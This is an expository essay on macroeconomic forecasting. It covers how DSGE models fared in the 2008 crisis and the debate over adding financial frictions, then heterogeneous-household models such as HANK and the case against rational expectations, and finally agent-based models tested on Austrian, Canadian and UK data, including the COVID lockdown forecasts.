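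The model's uncertainty bands were also wrong. In ordinary times they were too wide, so too many outcomes landed near the middle of the forecast range. Del Negro and Schorfheide think this is because the model was fitted partly to the turbulent years before 1984, so its estimate of volatility averaged turbulent and calm periods. That average was too low for the crisis, and the bands from October 2007 were far too narrow for the end of 2008.

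Other forecasters did little better. VoxEU's *Macroeconomic Model Comparisons and Forecast Competitions* summarizes a comparison of professional forecasts with those of a vector autoregression, an older Keynesian model and four newer models built on individual decisions. In the third quarter of 2008, every professional in the survey missed the downturn, and the models' forecasts were more optimistic than those of most professionals. In the fourth quarter, the models forecast growth for early 2009, and the professionals on average thought the worst was over. Output then shrank by more than 1% in the first quarter of 2009. From that point the models did fairly well, and in several cases they forecast the recovery better than the professionals.

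From late 2007 to the autumn of 2009, the typical one-quarter-ahead error for annualized growth was 4.8 percentage points for the Smets–Wouters model, 5.0 for the vector autoregression and 3.3 for the average professional forecast. Four quarters ahead, all three did poorly, with errors of 5.9, 5.6 and 5.4. When researchers started the Smets–Wouters model from the professionals' estimate of the current quarter, its one-quarter-ahead error fell to 4.2, so part of the professionals' advantage came from having more recent information.

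### Financial frictions and hindsight

The versions "with financial frictions" add a mechanism that Ben Bernanke, Gertler and Simon Gilchrist published in 1999. Firms pay more than the safe interest rate to borrow, and the extra charge grows when lenders consider them riskier or when they have less wealth of their own. The model can then also use the credit spread, the gap between the interest rates on medium-grade corporate bonds and ten-year US Treasury bonds. When the spread jumps, the model forecasts lower investment and output.

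With spreads for the final quarter of 2008 included, the model's forecast for that quarter was as good as the professional forecasters'. Del Negro and Schorfheide call this a "significant achievement" in their handbook chapter and a "small achievement" in their blog post with Herbst. "Small" seems right, because the model used a jump in spreads that had already happened to estimate how much output had probably fallen in the same three months. It did not forecast the jump itself. *Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models* (Del Negro, Giannoni and Schorfheide, 2014) similarly claims that a model available before the crisis predicts a sharp contraction once the financial stress of late 2008 is known. Such a prediction is useful to a central bank, which has to act before the output figures arrive, but it is not a warning of the crisis.

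This result partly reflects hindsight. The mechanism was almost a decade old, so nobody invented it to fit the crisis, but the researchers chose it and this spread in 2012, when everyone knew that finance had mattered. A forecaster in 2007 would have had little reason to choose them, because the version without frictions was more accurate on average over the whole forecast period. Christiano and colleagues add that the frictions that modelers had tried before the crisis barely changed how their model economies responded to shocks.

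Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide offer the best answer to the charge of hindsight. They combined the two versions, weighting each by its recent accuracy. The friction model's weight was well above zero even in quiet times, and it rose before Lehman failed, even when calculated using only the data available at the time. A central bank running both models would therefore have had a reason to shift toward the friction model in time, though judging by the July 2008 forecasts, this would have lowered a weak positive forecast to roughly zero.

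### The argument over what to change

Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate, made the most sweeping attack in 2017. In passages that Christiano and colleagues quote, he wrote that DSGE modelers treat the representative agent as a "religious tenet", leave out financial frictions, and can solve their large models only for small shocks. He argued that an adequate model must explain how a moderate shock can have large consequences. Christiano and colleagues answer each charge with counterexamples. Some modelers had included credit frictions since 1997, one 2007 model had households that could not borrow, and many newer models have differing households and large nonlinear effects. The panic among shadow banks is an example of a moderate shock with large consequences.

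These replies refute the claim that DSGE models cannot do such things, but they are a weaker defense of the models that central banks relied on in 2008. Christiano and colleagues themselves say that the core of the leading pre-crisis models has a representative household that never hits a borrowing limit, and that modelers normally work with linear approximations.

Paul Romer, in *The Trouble with Macroeconomics* (2016), objected that the models blame recessions on imaginary shocks, and that the modeler's assumptions determine much of what data should determine. In the debate that Bruegel reviewed, the economist Kevin Grier similarly complained that economists add frictions and shocks to make the models forecast well, with little regard for evidence about individuals. The crisis gives this objection some support. When Del Negro and Schorfheide used the basic model to explain the recession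 afterward, it attributed the recession mainly to shocks to the risk premium and to the efficiency of investment, which describe the financial crisis without explaining why it happened.

The defenders reply that more data can tell the shocks apart. According to one well-known estimate, shocks to the technology for producing capital cause about 50% of the variation in US output over the business cycle. When Christiano, Roberto Motto and Massimo Rostagno added financial data such as stock prices, the figure fell to 13%, because these shocks would make the stock market rise in recessions. Changes in the riskiness of individual firms took their place as an explanation. The added data did tell the shocks apart, as the defenders say, but the earlier estimate had looked just as scientific before then.

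Doyne Farmer and Duncan Foley wanted a different kind of model. In *Nature* in 2009, they argued that agent-based simulations could represent more complex and realistic financial interactions than the usual models, without assuming that the economy moves toward equilibrium. Their claim was about what future models could do, and how well those models have forecast is a separate question. Farmer has since taken a milder view. In *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, Axtell and Farmer see such simulations, with a few caveats, as a complement to conventional models, and expect evidence to decide between the two where they compete.

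Others wanted to repair DSGE models. In *Do DSGE Models Have a Future?* (2016), Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, judged them seriously flawed but improvable, and wanted economists to keep other kinds of model for other purposes. The "Rebuilding Macroeconomic Theory" project, led by David Vines and Samuel Wills, asked prominent economists what the standard model needed. Its 2018 report recommended more emphasis on financial frictions, limits on how rational people's expectations are, better foundations in individual behavior, and agents who differ from one another, which is the only one of the four proposals that concerns aggregation.

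A 2017 draft defense of DSGE models by Christiano and colleagues called people who dislike the models "dilettantes", as Noahpinion's *The Cackling Cartoon Villain Defense of DSGE* (2017) reported. The published version is calmer and concedes more. It accepts that the models did not show that the economy was becoming more vulnerable, and attributes this to a wider failure by academics, regulators and bankers, most of whom had not noticed how large shadow banking had become. It also says future models are unlikely to predict the time and nature of the next crisis.

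The defenders are right about timing. In the balance-sheet example, both outcomes are possible once assets fall to 110, and nothing in the accounts determines when creditors lose confidence. But the accounts show that the system has become fragile, and a regulator could act on that without knowing the date. Christiano and colleagues hope that DSGE models will eventually estimate the probability of a panic from data on normal times. Such estimates will be hard to check, because a rich country has a full-blown crisis only two or three times a century.

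Christiano and colleagues answer the charge that the models give no guidance by pointing to the institutions that use them. By 2018 these included the European Central Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the central banks of Canada, the Czech Republic, Israel, Sweden and Switzerland. Federal Reserve staff used two DSGE models alongside others to simulate scenarios and policy options before each interest-rate meeting. The New York Fed's model, which had come to include financial frictions, forecast the slow recovery after the crisis better than the Federal Reserve's policymakers did. Christiano and colleagues say the models have met "the market test". Their use shows that policymakers find them useful, but central banks were also using them before 2008.

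### What the single household got wrong

Judging roughly from the January 2009 forecasts, the representative household contributed little to the forecast error. The basic model's forecast was 2.2 percentage points too high. Adding financial frictions and earlier spread data removed 0.5 points, and adding the latest financial data removed another 1.3. That left an error of 0.4 points in a model that still had a representative household. Differences among households may explain some of the remaining error, or some of what the spreads captured indirectly, but they were not the main omission from that forecast.

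They matter more for how the recession spread. Through banks, one family's mortgage is another family's savings, so these debts cancel out in a model with one household. US house prices rose about 2.5-fold between 1991 and 2006 and then fell. The fall could lead families with large mortgages and few other assets to cut their spending sharply, but the model's single household has no such reason to cut back because it owes money only to itself.

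Aggregation failed most clearly in modeling the effects of promises to keep interest rates low, which central banks turned to once rates had reached zero. In the consumption equation above, the weights on past and future consumption add up to 1, so the equation does not discount the future. A real interest rate that the household expects in five years affects its spending today as much as the current rate does. This makes promises about future rates powerful. In Del Negro and Schorfheide's model, if the Federal Reserve had announced in spring 2011 that it would hold its rate at 1% for a year instead of near zero, growth would have dropped by about 0.75 percentage points in that quarter alone, or 3 points at an annual rate.

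Economists call this the forward guidance puzzle, and modeling many different households is an obvious way to resolve it. A family at its borrowing limit can't respond to a promise about interest rates in five years by spending more today. But the puzzle also shrinks considerably if modelers keep the single household and assume that firms set prices using outdated information. A model can therefore get the effects of forward guidance right and still have the wrong households, so economists also need data on how different families respond when interest rates change.

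## Household differences and the effect of interest rates

A well-known 1998 calculation suggested that economists could forecast an economy's totals from average household wealth, without knowing how that wealth was distributed. This gave macroeconomists a respectable reason to keep a single household in their models. In a 2018 model with more realistic household finances, however, the distribution mattered a great deal for how a cut in interest rates raised spending.

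### When average wealth is enough

Per Krusell and Anthony Smith made the 1998 calculation with a heterogeneous-agent model in which households differ because of luck. Workers lose and find jobs at random, and households save because they cannot buy insurance against unemployment. The whole economy also alternates between good and bad times. Firms use the households' savings as capital, so total savings and productivity determine wages and the interest rate.

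A household deciding how much to save needs a forecast of future wages and interest rates. These depend on what all other households will save, and so in principle on the entire distribution of wealth. Krusell and Smith let households use only the average, and looked for a forecasting rule that would prove correct if everyone believed it:

1. Guess a rule that predicts next quarter's average wealth from this quarter's average and the state of productivity.
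2. Work out the best saving plan for a household that believes the rule.
3. Simulate thousands of households that follow the plan, and record their average wealth each quarter.
4. Fit a new rule to this record, and repeat until the rule households believe matches the record they produce.

Krusell and Smith's rule fit almost perfectly. In *Accuracy of models with heterogeneous agents*, Den Haan (2010) gives a version in which the logarithm of average wealth equals a constant, plus a term for productivity, plus 0.964 times the previous quarter's logarithm of average wealth. This version's R², the share of the variation in average wealth that it explains, is 0.999997. Krusell and Smith called this result *approximate aggregation*.

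It works because saving in this economy nearly meets Gorman's condition. If every household keeps 97 cents of each extra dollar until the next quarter, moving wealth between households leaves next quarter's total wealth unchanged. The poorest households would spend much of an extra dollar, but they own very little. Suppose the poorest fifth own 1% of all wealth and keep only 50 cents of an extra dollar. If a tenth of their wealth moves to everyone else, next quarter's total rises by 47 cents for each dollar moved, an overall increase of less than 0.05% of all wealth.

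The argument depends on which total the analyst wants to forecast. Poor households hold almost none of the wealth but do a substantial part of the spending, so their behavior can have little effect on total wealth and a large effect on total spending. Similarly, a developer who models 10,000 agents as copies of one average agent might forecast their total computing time well but the number of files they delete badly, if a few overloaded agents use little of the time but delete most of the files. The argument also depends on the kind of disturbance. Even in Krusell and Smith's model economy, average wealth is not enough to forecast the effects of a tax change that shifts wealth directly from one group to another.

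### How a near-perfect fit can mislead

R² measures the rule's accuracy one quarter at a time, and each forecast starts from the true average, so errors never accumulate. Den Haan demonstrated the problem by replacing the rule's 0.964 with a wrong number, 0.864. After ten quarters, 69% of any gap between wealth and its normal level remains with the original number, but only 23% remains with the wrong one.

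Yet each one-quarter forecast misses by only a tenth of the current gap. R² compares squared quantities, so these errors amount to a hundredth of the variance, and the spoiled rule still has an R² of 0.99. In a simulation that uses this rule, wealth typically strays 1.1% from normal, when the true figure is 2.5%. Den Haan (2010), in *Assessing the accuracy of the aggregate law of motion*, concludes that R² has "fatal flaws" as a test, since even at 0.9999 the true fluctuations can be 14% larger than the rule implies.

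Den Haan proposes running the rule on its own, with the same starting point and shocks as the full simulation, and measuring the largest gap between the two. In a plot of this test for the Krusell–Smith economy, the largest error is 0.114%, so approximate aggregation still holds there. Krusell and Smith had also checked forecasts 100 periods ahead, which Den Haan considers just as demanding. The criticism therefore applies mainly to economists who report only a high R².

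Some rules with an excellent R² fail the harder test. In one artificial economy, the effect of a shock depends on whether wealth starts at or below its normal level. A linear rule ignores this difference. In every simulation, its R² was at least 0.9998, but its largest error was at least 1.8%, in a series that typically varies by 2.5%.

### A rate cut when many households have no cash

Between a quarter and a third of US households hold almost no *liquid* wealth, money they can spend at short notice. Many of them are not poor, because they own a house or have a retirement account. *Monetary Policy According to HANK* (Kaplan, Moll and Violante, 2018) includes such households in its model. HANK stands for "heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian". In New Keynesian models, such as the Smets–Wouters model, prices adjust slowly.

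Households in HANK can save in a liquid account, which pays 2% a year, or in illiquid assets such as housing, which pay 5.7% but cost money to buy or sell. Kaplan and colleagues chose those costs so that 10% of households have no wealth of either kind and about 20% have only illiquid wealth, as in US data.

These households spend much of any extra income. On average, households in the model spend 16% of an unexpected $500 within a quarter, which is within the 15–25% range of estimates from the US tax rebates of 2001 and the stimulus payments of 2008. A representative household that lives forever would spread the money over its whole future, spending about half a percent of it per quarter.

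Kaplan and colleagues simulated a surprise rate cut that fades within about six quarters, and split the rise in spending into two parts. The *direct effect* is how much household spending would change if interest rates fell but wages, taxes and government payments stayed the same. The *indirect effect* is how much it changes in response to the changes in income that follow.

With a representative household, 99% of the effect is direct, both in the simplest version and in the Smets–Wouters model. In HANK, 19% is direct. Higher wages account for 51%. Another 32% comes from larger government payments, which rise because the government pays less interest on its debt and collects more tax. Changes in share prices and in the return on illiquid assets subtract 2%.

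A slightly lower interest rate has little direct effect on a household without liquid savings, because it has nothing to withdraw when saving becomes less attractive and would pay 8% to borrow. The direct effect is also weak for many households with some savings. They earn less interest after the cut, they may run out of cash later, and some respond by moving money into illiquid assets instead of spending it.

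The 19% comes from a model and has not been observed. It is fairly robust within that model, since the indirect share stayed near 80% when Kaplan and colleagues changed the borrowing limit, the cost of borrowing and the cost of trading illiquid assets. The size of the total effect is less certain because it depends heavily on how much of firms' profits goes straight into illiquid accounts. Raising that fraction from a third to all of profits cuts the response of spending by 30%. Lowering it to a tenth more than doubles the response, but also implies implausibly large swings in investment.

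Households in HANK respond only to economy-wide prices and government policy, so HANK is itself a mean-field model. Its results are therefore evidence only against modeling all households as a single household.

### The same total through different channels

In a model with only two groups, the channels can change while the total stays the same. Suppose households earn and spend $1,000 billion a quarter. Savers, who receive 70% of all income, respond to interest rates but barely to temporary changes in income. Spenders receive the other 30% and spend all of it immediately.

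The central bank cuts its annual rate by one point, and savers spend 0.5% more, which is $3.5 billion. This money becomes someone's income. Spenders receive 30% of it, or $1.05 billion, and spend that too. They then receive 30% of the $1.05 billion, and so on. The sum is

3.5 + 1.05 + 0.315 + … = 3.5/(1 − 0.3) = $5 billion

If everyone were a saver, the rise would be 0.5% of $1,000 billion, which is also $5 billion. With spenders, the direct effect is only 70% as large, but repeated rounds of spending multiply it by 1/0.7. The two factors cancel for any share of spenders. In 2015, Iván Werning found that total spending also responds to interest rates as if there were one household in a more complex model, where households differ and cannot fully insure themselves.

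Florin Bilbiie's work implies that this equality holds exactly in the two-group model only if people will work any number of extra hours without a higher wage. It also fails once the government has debt. Suppose the government owes $1,000 billion and pays spenders 30% of what it saves in interest. The rate cut saves it $2.5 billion per quarter, so spenders receive $0.75 billion. This grows to about $1.07 billion through further rounds of spending, which raises the total effect to $6.07 billion. Savers do not respond to their share, because they lose the same amount in interest on the government bonds they own.

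Kaplan and colleagues calculated the following effects, where one point off the quarterly rate is four points off the annual rate:

| Model | Rise in spending per point off the quarterly rate | Direct share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simplest representative household | 2.00% | 99% |
| Smets–Wouters | 0.74% | 99% |
| Savers and spenders, no government debt | 2.00% | 69% |
| Savers and spenders, with government debt | 2.43% | 57% |
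| HANK, government pays out its savings | 2.93% | 19% |
| HANK, government reduces its debt | 1.68% | 42% |

The Smets–Wouters figure is low mainly because of the household's habits. One HANK total is above the figure for the simplest representative household and the other is below it, depending on what the government does with its interest savings. Adding a second group of households brings the model closer to HANK, but the direct share is still far too high because the savers never worry about running out of cash.

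Someone who needs only the total can therefore sometimes model a single household, but they have to know that fiscal policy will respond as it did in the data used to fit the model. Chang and coauthors tested this kind of shortcut by generating data from an economy of many households facing individual risks and fitting a representative-agent model to the totals. In the fitted model, the aggregation error appeared as random changes in the household's tastes. The model's parameters shifted when policy changed, as Lucas had warned, and its forecasts of the effects of fiscal policy were often inaccurate.

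The timing of a rate cut can also affect total spending. In a model with a representative household, a sharp, short cut and a small, lasting one have the same immediate effect on spending if the reductions add up to the same amount. In HANK, the sharp cut has a larger effect. However, when the government pays out its interest savings, both kinds of model predict nearly the same inflation for a given rise in output, because they describe firms' pricing in the same way. A central bank interested only in that trade-off would lose little by using the simpler model.

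### Forecasting an entire distribution

To keep the HANK calculation manageable, Kaplan and colleagues modeled a single unexpected shock, after which every household knows exactly how wages and interest rates will develop. In reality, new shocks keep arriving, and households have to form expectations about future prices that nobody can know.

Most macroeconomists assume *rational expectations*, which John Muth proposed in 1961. Under this assumption, people assign the same probabilities to future prices as the model generates. Moll (2024), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, argues that this becomes highly implausible when households differ. For example, someone deciding whether to take out a mortgage needs to forecast interest rates, which depend on how much every household will own. A person with rational expectations would therefore forecast the whole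 distribution of wealth, which requires knowing how everyone else will save in every circumstance.

Write x for a household's own income and wealth, G for the distribution of income and wealth across all households, and z for productivity. The value V of the household's situation, if it makes the best choices, satisfies

V(x, G, z) = maximum of [satisfaction now + β × expected V(x′, G′, z′)]

where β is the weight on the future and a prime marks next quarter's value. Mathematicians who study mean-field games call this the *Master equation*, and its nickname is the "Monster equation". If an economist sorts households into 100,000 combinations of income and wealth, G is a list of 100,000 numbers, and V must have a value for every possible list.

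The household can't avoid this problem by tracking only wages and interest rates. Two economies may have the same prices today while debts are spread evenly in one and concentrated among insecure workers in the other. Their prices will probably diverge, and the household can't tell from today's prices which economy it is in. A computer can easily update G from one quarter to the next once it knows how households behave, but the problem becomes so large only because each household's decisions depend on a forecast of G.

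Economists usually avoid the Master equation by allowing a single surprise or by linearizing the model, and both methods are unsuitable for studying financial crises. Moll illustrates this with a system whose state X drifts at the rate X − X³ and is also moved by random shocks. It has stable resting points at 1, which could stand for normal times, and at −1, which could stand for a depressed economy. A linear approximation around 1 includes only a pull back toward 1. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.5 per unit of time, the approximation implies that X is below zero about 0.003% of the time. In the actual system, X is below zero half the time, because once a run of bad shocks pushes it past zero, it drifts toward −1 and tends to stay near there for a while.

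Researchers can capture such switches by solving the full Master equation, but this takes so much computation that their models of crises remain highly simplified. Krusell and Smith's method takes less computation and can handle nonlinear economies, but Moll objects that real people don't forecast average wealth either. Moll prefers a variant in which households forecast wages and interest rates directly, but wants a more systematic theory of how they do so.

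### What could replace rational expectations

Unlike most agent-based modelers, Moll would keep the assumptions that households optimize and that markets clear. A replacement for rational price forecasts should meet three criteria:

1. It should make the household's problem easier to compute. This rules out theories that start from the rational forecast and then distort it, because someone must still compute the rational forecast.
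2. It should fit the evidence on what people expect. Surveys find, for example, that people disagree widely about the future, while under rational expectations everyone in these models holds the same beliefs.
3. Beliefs should respond to reality. In stable conditions they should come close to the actual behavior of prices, and they should change when policy changes.

Learning from experience is one candidate. A household might forecast next quarter's interest rate as the average of all the rates it has seen. If nine quarters averaged 4% and the tenth brings 5%, its forecast rises to 4.1%. This rule is easy to compute and becomes accurate if conditions stay the same, but it adapts slowly to a new policy. Moll says he does not know of a rule that satisfies all three criteria.

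As Moll recounts it, the original case for rational expectations rested on the faults of the alternatives. Economists in the 1960s often assumed that people extrapolate past prices using a fixed formula. Lucas and Edward Prescott objected in 1971 that the resulting errors would be persistent, costly and easy to correct. Thomas Sargent has pointed out that beliefs can be wrong in infinitely many ways but right in only one, so an economist who abandons rational expectations faces a bewildering choice of replacements. Moll's second and third criteria are meant to narrow that choice.

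Defenders can also reply that nobody needs to solve the Master equation. Sargent and Albert Marcet, among others, proved that, under certain conditions, people who fit simple statistical rules to past data end up with rational expectations. Moll answers that this may take a very long time, and that households whose rules leave out the distribution will settle on forecasts that differ from the rational ones.

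Assuming that households are fully rational may do little harm in ordinary times. In the Krusell–Smith economy, for example, a household can forecast almost perfectly by tracking only average wealth. Learning helps much less with financial crises, which are so rare that most households entering one have little experience of how it will affect their wages or the value of their homes. Rational expectations are therefore hardest to defend in crises, the episodes that economists most want to explain.

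## Agent-based models tested as economic forecasters

When Farmer and Foley argued for agent-based models in 2009, they considered forecasting a real economy possible but ambitious. For the next decade, modelers mostly showed that their simulations could produce realistic-looking booms, crashes and inequality. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) compared one such model's GDP and inflation forecasts with those of standard models and found them about as accurate. However, the model's agents differ from one another in important ways less than their number suggests.

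### A simulated agent for every Austrian

The model represents Austria at full scale. It has 4.7 million people who work or want to work, 4.1 million who do neither, and more than half a million firms in 62 industries, along with a government, banks and foreign customers. Each simulated quarter has five steps:

1. Every firm and household forecasts growth and inflation with a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), a rule that predicts the next value of a series from its current value alone. Agents re-estimate the rule as new data arrive.
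2. Firms use these forecasts to set prices and plan output, then look for workers and loans.
3. Firms produce according to fixed recipes, so a firm that runs short of one input cannot substitute another.
4. Customers pick firms at random, with better odds for large and cheap ones, and buy until their budgets or the firms' stocks run out.
5. The model updates everyone's accounts. Firms that owe more than they own go bankrupt, and new ones replace them.

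Random shocks also affect expectations, trade and government spending. To make a forecast, Poledna and colleagues set the model to match the economy in a chosen quarter, run it 500 times for up to 12 quarters, and average the results.

Most of the model's numbers come from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The model takes its population from the census and each industry's mix of inputs from input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Its households spend 94% of their disposable income on consumption, a share chosen so that their total spending matches the national accounts.

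Every household, rich or poor, plans to spend the same 94% of its disposable income. This is essentially Gorman's condition, so moving disposable income between households leaves total planned spending unchanged, unlike in HANK. The agents in the Austrian model also all use the same forecasting rule. Modeling them individually matters mainly in the markets, where some firms find customers and others go bankrupt.

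### Errors in ordinary quarters

Poledna and colleagues made forecasts from 39 starting quarters between 2010 and 2019. They compared them with those of a DSGE model in the style of Smets and Wouters, an AR(1), a vector autoregression and a vector error correction model, which adds long-run relationships between the series to a vector autoregression. The typical (root-mean-square) errors for the level of GDP, in percent, were:

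| Quarters ahead | Agent-based | DSGE | AR(1) | Vector autoregression | Error correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.26 | 1.78 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 2.19 | 2.16 | 2.12 | 4.06 | 1.34 |
| 12 | 2.97 | 2.78 | 2.89 | 5.83 | 2.06 |

The agent-based model, the DSGE model and the AR(1) were practically tied at every horizon. The error correction model, which has no agents, did best throughout, although it forecast inflation less accurately than the agent-based model. Many of these differences could be due to chance. A ten-year test contains only three non-overlapping three-year spans, so even at 12 quarters, where the agent-based model's error was half the vector autoregression's, the difference is not statistically significant.

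The tie with the AR(1) probably arises because the simulated firms themselves forecast output with an AR(1) and plan their production accordingly. If they all expect growth of 0.4% and have enough workers and materials, they produce 0.4% more and pay out more income, and their forecast comes true. In quiet times, then, the simulation of 8.8 million agents largely reproduces the firms' own AR(1) forecast.

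The agent-based model's detail was supposed to improve forecasts for individual industries, but the results were mixed. Its error in forecasting construction one quarter ahead was 24% smaller than a vector autoregression's. For real estate three years ahead, its error was almost four times the vector autoregression's, partly because statisticians estimate much of that industry's output from notional rents.

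Poledna and colleagues used revised data and Austrian input–output tables, which appear four to five years late, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. Testing models on such data is a fair way to compare how well they fit an economy, but it overstates how well a central bank would have forecast with them.

The Bank of Canada has since adapted the model for its own use. *CANVAS*, by Hommes, He and colleagues, describes a version with 19 industries and one agent for every hundred real ones, which the bank uses to support projections and compare policy scenarios. An early version, presented in Bank of Canada slides (2021), had smaller errors than a vector autoregression for 2010 to 2019. The published version is competitive with a vector autoregression and beats the bank's large DSGE model at forecasting GDP growth and consumption. This is a more demanding comparison than the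 Austrian one because the bank relies on that DSGE model. Hommes and colleagues also write that the Austrian model "significantly" outperforms its rivals in the long run, but the Austrian GDP results do not support this.

Other researchers have had varying success with the same design. Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti tested it on Austria and Italy and found it about as accurate as basic econometric models. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) adds housing markets and households that differ in income, wealth and consumption, and covers all 38 OECD countries. Its model beat the Austrian design and an AR(1) by a highly significant margin. This is the best evidence so far that more realistic agents improve ordinary forecasts. But the 38 countries share booms and recessions, so they amount to fewer than 38 independent tests. The AR(1)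 was also not the strongest statistical competitor in Austria.

### Forecasting the path of a lockdown

A model that forecasts no better than a simple rule in ordinary quarters may still be useful after a shock unlike any in the data used to fit the rule. Poledna and colleagues first tested this indirectly, by giving each model Austria's actual later exports and imports. The agent-based model and the AR(1) also received actual government consumption. The error in the agent-based model's three-year GDP forecasts fell from 2.97% to 1.26%. But the AR(1)'s error fell to 1.44% and the DSGE model's to 0.97%, so most of the improvement came from the added information rather than the simulated agents.

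Poledna and colleagues put the model to a real test in April 2020, when they published forecasts of the effect of Austria's first lockdown. They supplied it with the March rise in unemployment in each industry and a consultancy's projections of trade, and assumed that the shutdown would end in mid-May. The model forecast that GDP would fall by slightly more than 6% in 2020, and GDP fell by 6.6%. This accuracy was partly luck, since Austria locked down again in November. For 2021, the model and the country's main forecasting institutes gave similar forecasts. The model's was growth of a little over 2.5%, but the economy grew by more than 4%.

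In May 2020, Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2020), in *Production networks and epidemic spreading*, published a similar forecast for the UK. Their model follows 55 industries day by day. It starts by estimating how many workers each industry loses:

share of workers lost = (1 − share who can work from home) × (1 − share of the industry that is essential)

An industry where 40% of workers can work from home and half the work is essential loses 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of its labor. Consumers meanwhile avoid restaurants and travel. The losses then spread to suppliers, which receive fewer orders, and to business customers, which receive fewer deliveries and can keep producing only until their stocks run out.

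How far the losses spread depends on which inputs each industry can do without. If a model assumes that every industry needs all its inputs in fixed proportions, closing restaurants would stop steel production, because steel companies buy restaurant meals for their staff. Pichler and colleagues had industry analysts judge whether each industry could produce for two months without each of its inputs, and in their model only a lack of critical inputs can halt production.

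They forecast that GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5% below its level at the end of 2019. The actual fall was 22.1%. The Bank of England had forecast roughly 30%, and the median of other forecasts implied about 18%. The forecast appeared more than halfway through the quarter, but almost three months before the first official estimate.

Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the propagation of pandemic shocks with a dynamic input-output model*, later checked the details, using a slightly revised model with the same overall forecast:

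| Change from the last quarter of 2019 | Model | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private consumption | −21.3% | −25.3% |
| Investment | −29.7% | −26.3% |
| Exports | −27.8% | −23.3% |
| Imports | −23.9% | −30.6% |
| Wages and salaries | −4.3% | −1.1% |
| Profits | −22.3% | −26.7% |

Most of these errors are several times larger than the error for GDP, so the GDP forecast was accurate partly because errors canceled. The model also forecast car production at 63% of its normal level. Actual production was just over 20% of normal, because manufacturers closed plants voluntarily and international supply chains broke down. Many institutions forecast that quarter, so one of them was likely to come close by chance. The correlation of 0.75 between forecast and actual output across industries is better evidence for the model, although some of that correlation comes directly from the assumed shocks.

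Pichler and colleagues see this as the first successful real-time forecast by a model in the agent-based, out-of-equilibrium tradition. Yet the model has one representative firm per industry and one representative household. The lockdown affected restaurants and software companies very differently, so the model had to represent industries separately. Differences among households probably mattered less than usual because the government was paying 80% of furloughed workers' wages. In the model, reopening only a few industries can reduce total output, because the reopened industries compete for scarce inputs with those already running. A model with a single industry could not produce this result.

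The forecast was very sensitive to the assumed loss of labor and to how the model treated missing inputs. Pichler and colleagues used early employment figures from Washington state to choose among three versions of the critical-input rule. UK data later supported a different version, though the choice hardly changed the GDP forecast.

### Rules, parameters and rival models

Critics have long objected that agent-based models have so many free parameters that a modeler can make them reproduce almost anything. Christopher Sims called the underlying problem the "wilderness of bounded rationality". If a model can produce any pattern, the fact that it produces booms and crashes is weak evidence for it. Poledna and colleagues respond by taking most parameters from official data and testing forecasts on quarters that were not used to fit the model. This answers the objection well as far as parameter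 values and forecasts are concerned.

National accounts don't determine which rules the agents should follow. The accounts show that households spent 94% of their income, but not whether households would keep doing so while their neighbors were losing their jobs. In CANVAS, a firm that makes 100 units and receives orders for 105 raises its price by 5% if it charges less than its competitors' average, and otherwise plans 5% more output, before adjusting for costs and expected inflation. Laboratory experiments and surveys of managers support rules of this kind, but they would support many similar ones too. An AI developer who writes rules for 10,000 simulated agents has the same difficulty. Logs from normal weeks show how often an agent retries a failed request, but not what it does when every request is failing. Using language models as the simulated agents avoids hand-written rules, but those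 models may not behave like the population of interest.

Axtell and Farmer expect better data to reduce the problem. Modelers can increasingly use administrative and commercial records of individual people and firms, and can base agents' rules on laboratory and field experiments. They can then test whether a model reproduces those individual records as well as the totals. Axtell and Farmer compare each simulation run to a theorem, since it shows that certain starting conditions and rules are sufficient for a certain outcome. Other rules may produce the same outcome.

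*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) models the Austrian economy with about 2,000 workers, who form about 340 firms. Workers start firms where they see unmet demand, and firms close when they run out of money. Neither workers nor firms forecast growth or inflation, and the input–output table supplies nearly everything else in the model. In the five years that Jaraiz classes as free of crisis, the model's average error for Austrian growth was 0.42 percentage points, close to the best professional forecaster's 0.48. In the other four years, it was about 2.2 points. With the same rules, the model overestimated German growth by an average of 3.7 points and French growth by 2.8.

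Growth in Poledna and colleagues' model depends heavily on agents' expectations. Jaraiz's agents form no expectations, yet both models forecast Austria's economy well in quiet years, so this accuracy is weak evidence for either mechanism. Data on individual firms could help distinguish the mechanisms, but only if the modeler didn't use the data to build the model. Jaraiz reports that the model produced a realistic distribution of firm sizes without being given one, which counts as a successful test. Poledna and colleagues started their model with a realistic distribution, so the same match isn't evidence for their model.

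### Crises that have not begun

None of these forecasts predicted a crisis before it began. In both lockdown forecasts, the modelers already knew that the shock had happened and roughly which industries it had hit. To predict a crisis like that of 2008, which the DSGE models missed, a model would have to generate the collapse from conditions that looked normal.

The models above are poorly equipped to forecast economic crises. The simulated Austrian economy tends to return to steady growth unless a large outside shock hits it. CANVAS leaves out residential mortgages and has a single representative bank, so one bank's failure cannot spread to others. Jaraiz discards runs that end in runaway inflation or mass bankruptcy. Those collapses may well be artifacts of having so few agents, but discarding them all also prevents the model from forecasting a real collapse.

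Averaging the runs can also hide a rare recession. If GDP falls by 8% in 25 of 500 runs and grows by 2% in the rest, the average forecast is growth of 1.5%, which looks like an ordinary year. A central bank would learn more from the 25 runs in which GDP falls than from the average.

In *Forecasting economic crises*, Hommes and Poledna (2026) address this gap by applying a model of the euro area to the Great Recession, the sovereign debt crisis and COVID-19. They argue that simulating agents directly preserves the feedback loops that linearized DSGE models lose. That is a real advantage, but all three crises had happened by the time they released a 2023 working paper, *Analyzing and forecasting economic crises with an agent-based model*. They therefore knew what their model needed to explain, as did the economists who added credit spreads to DSGE models after 2008.

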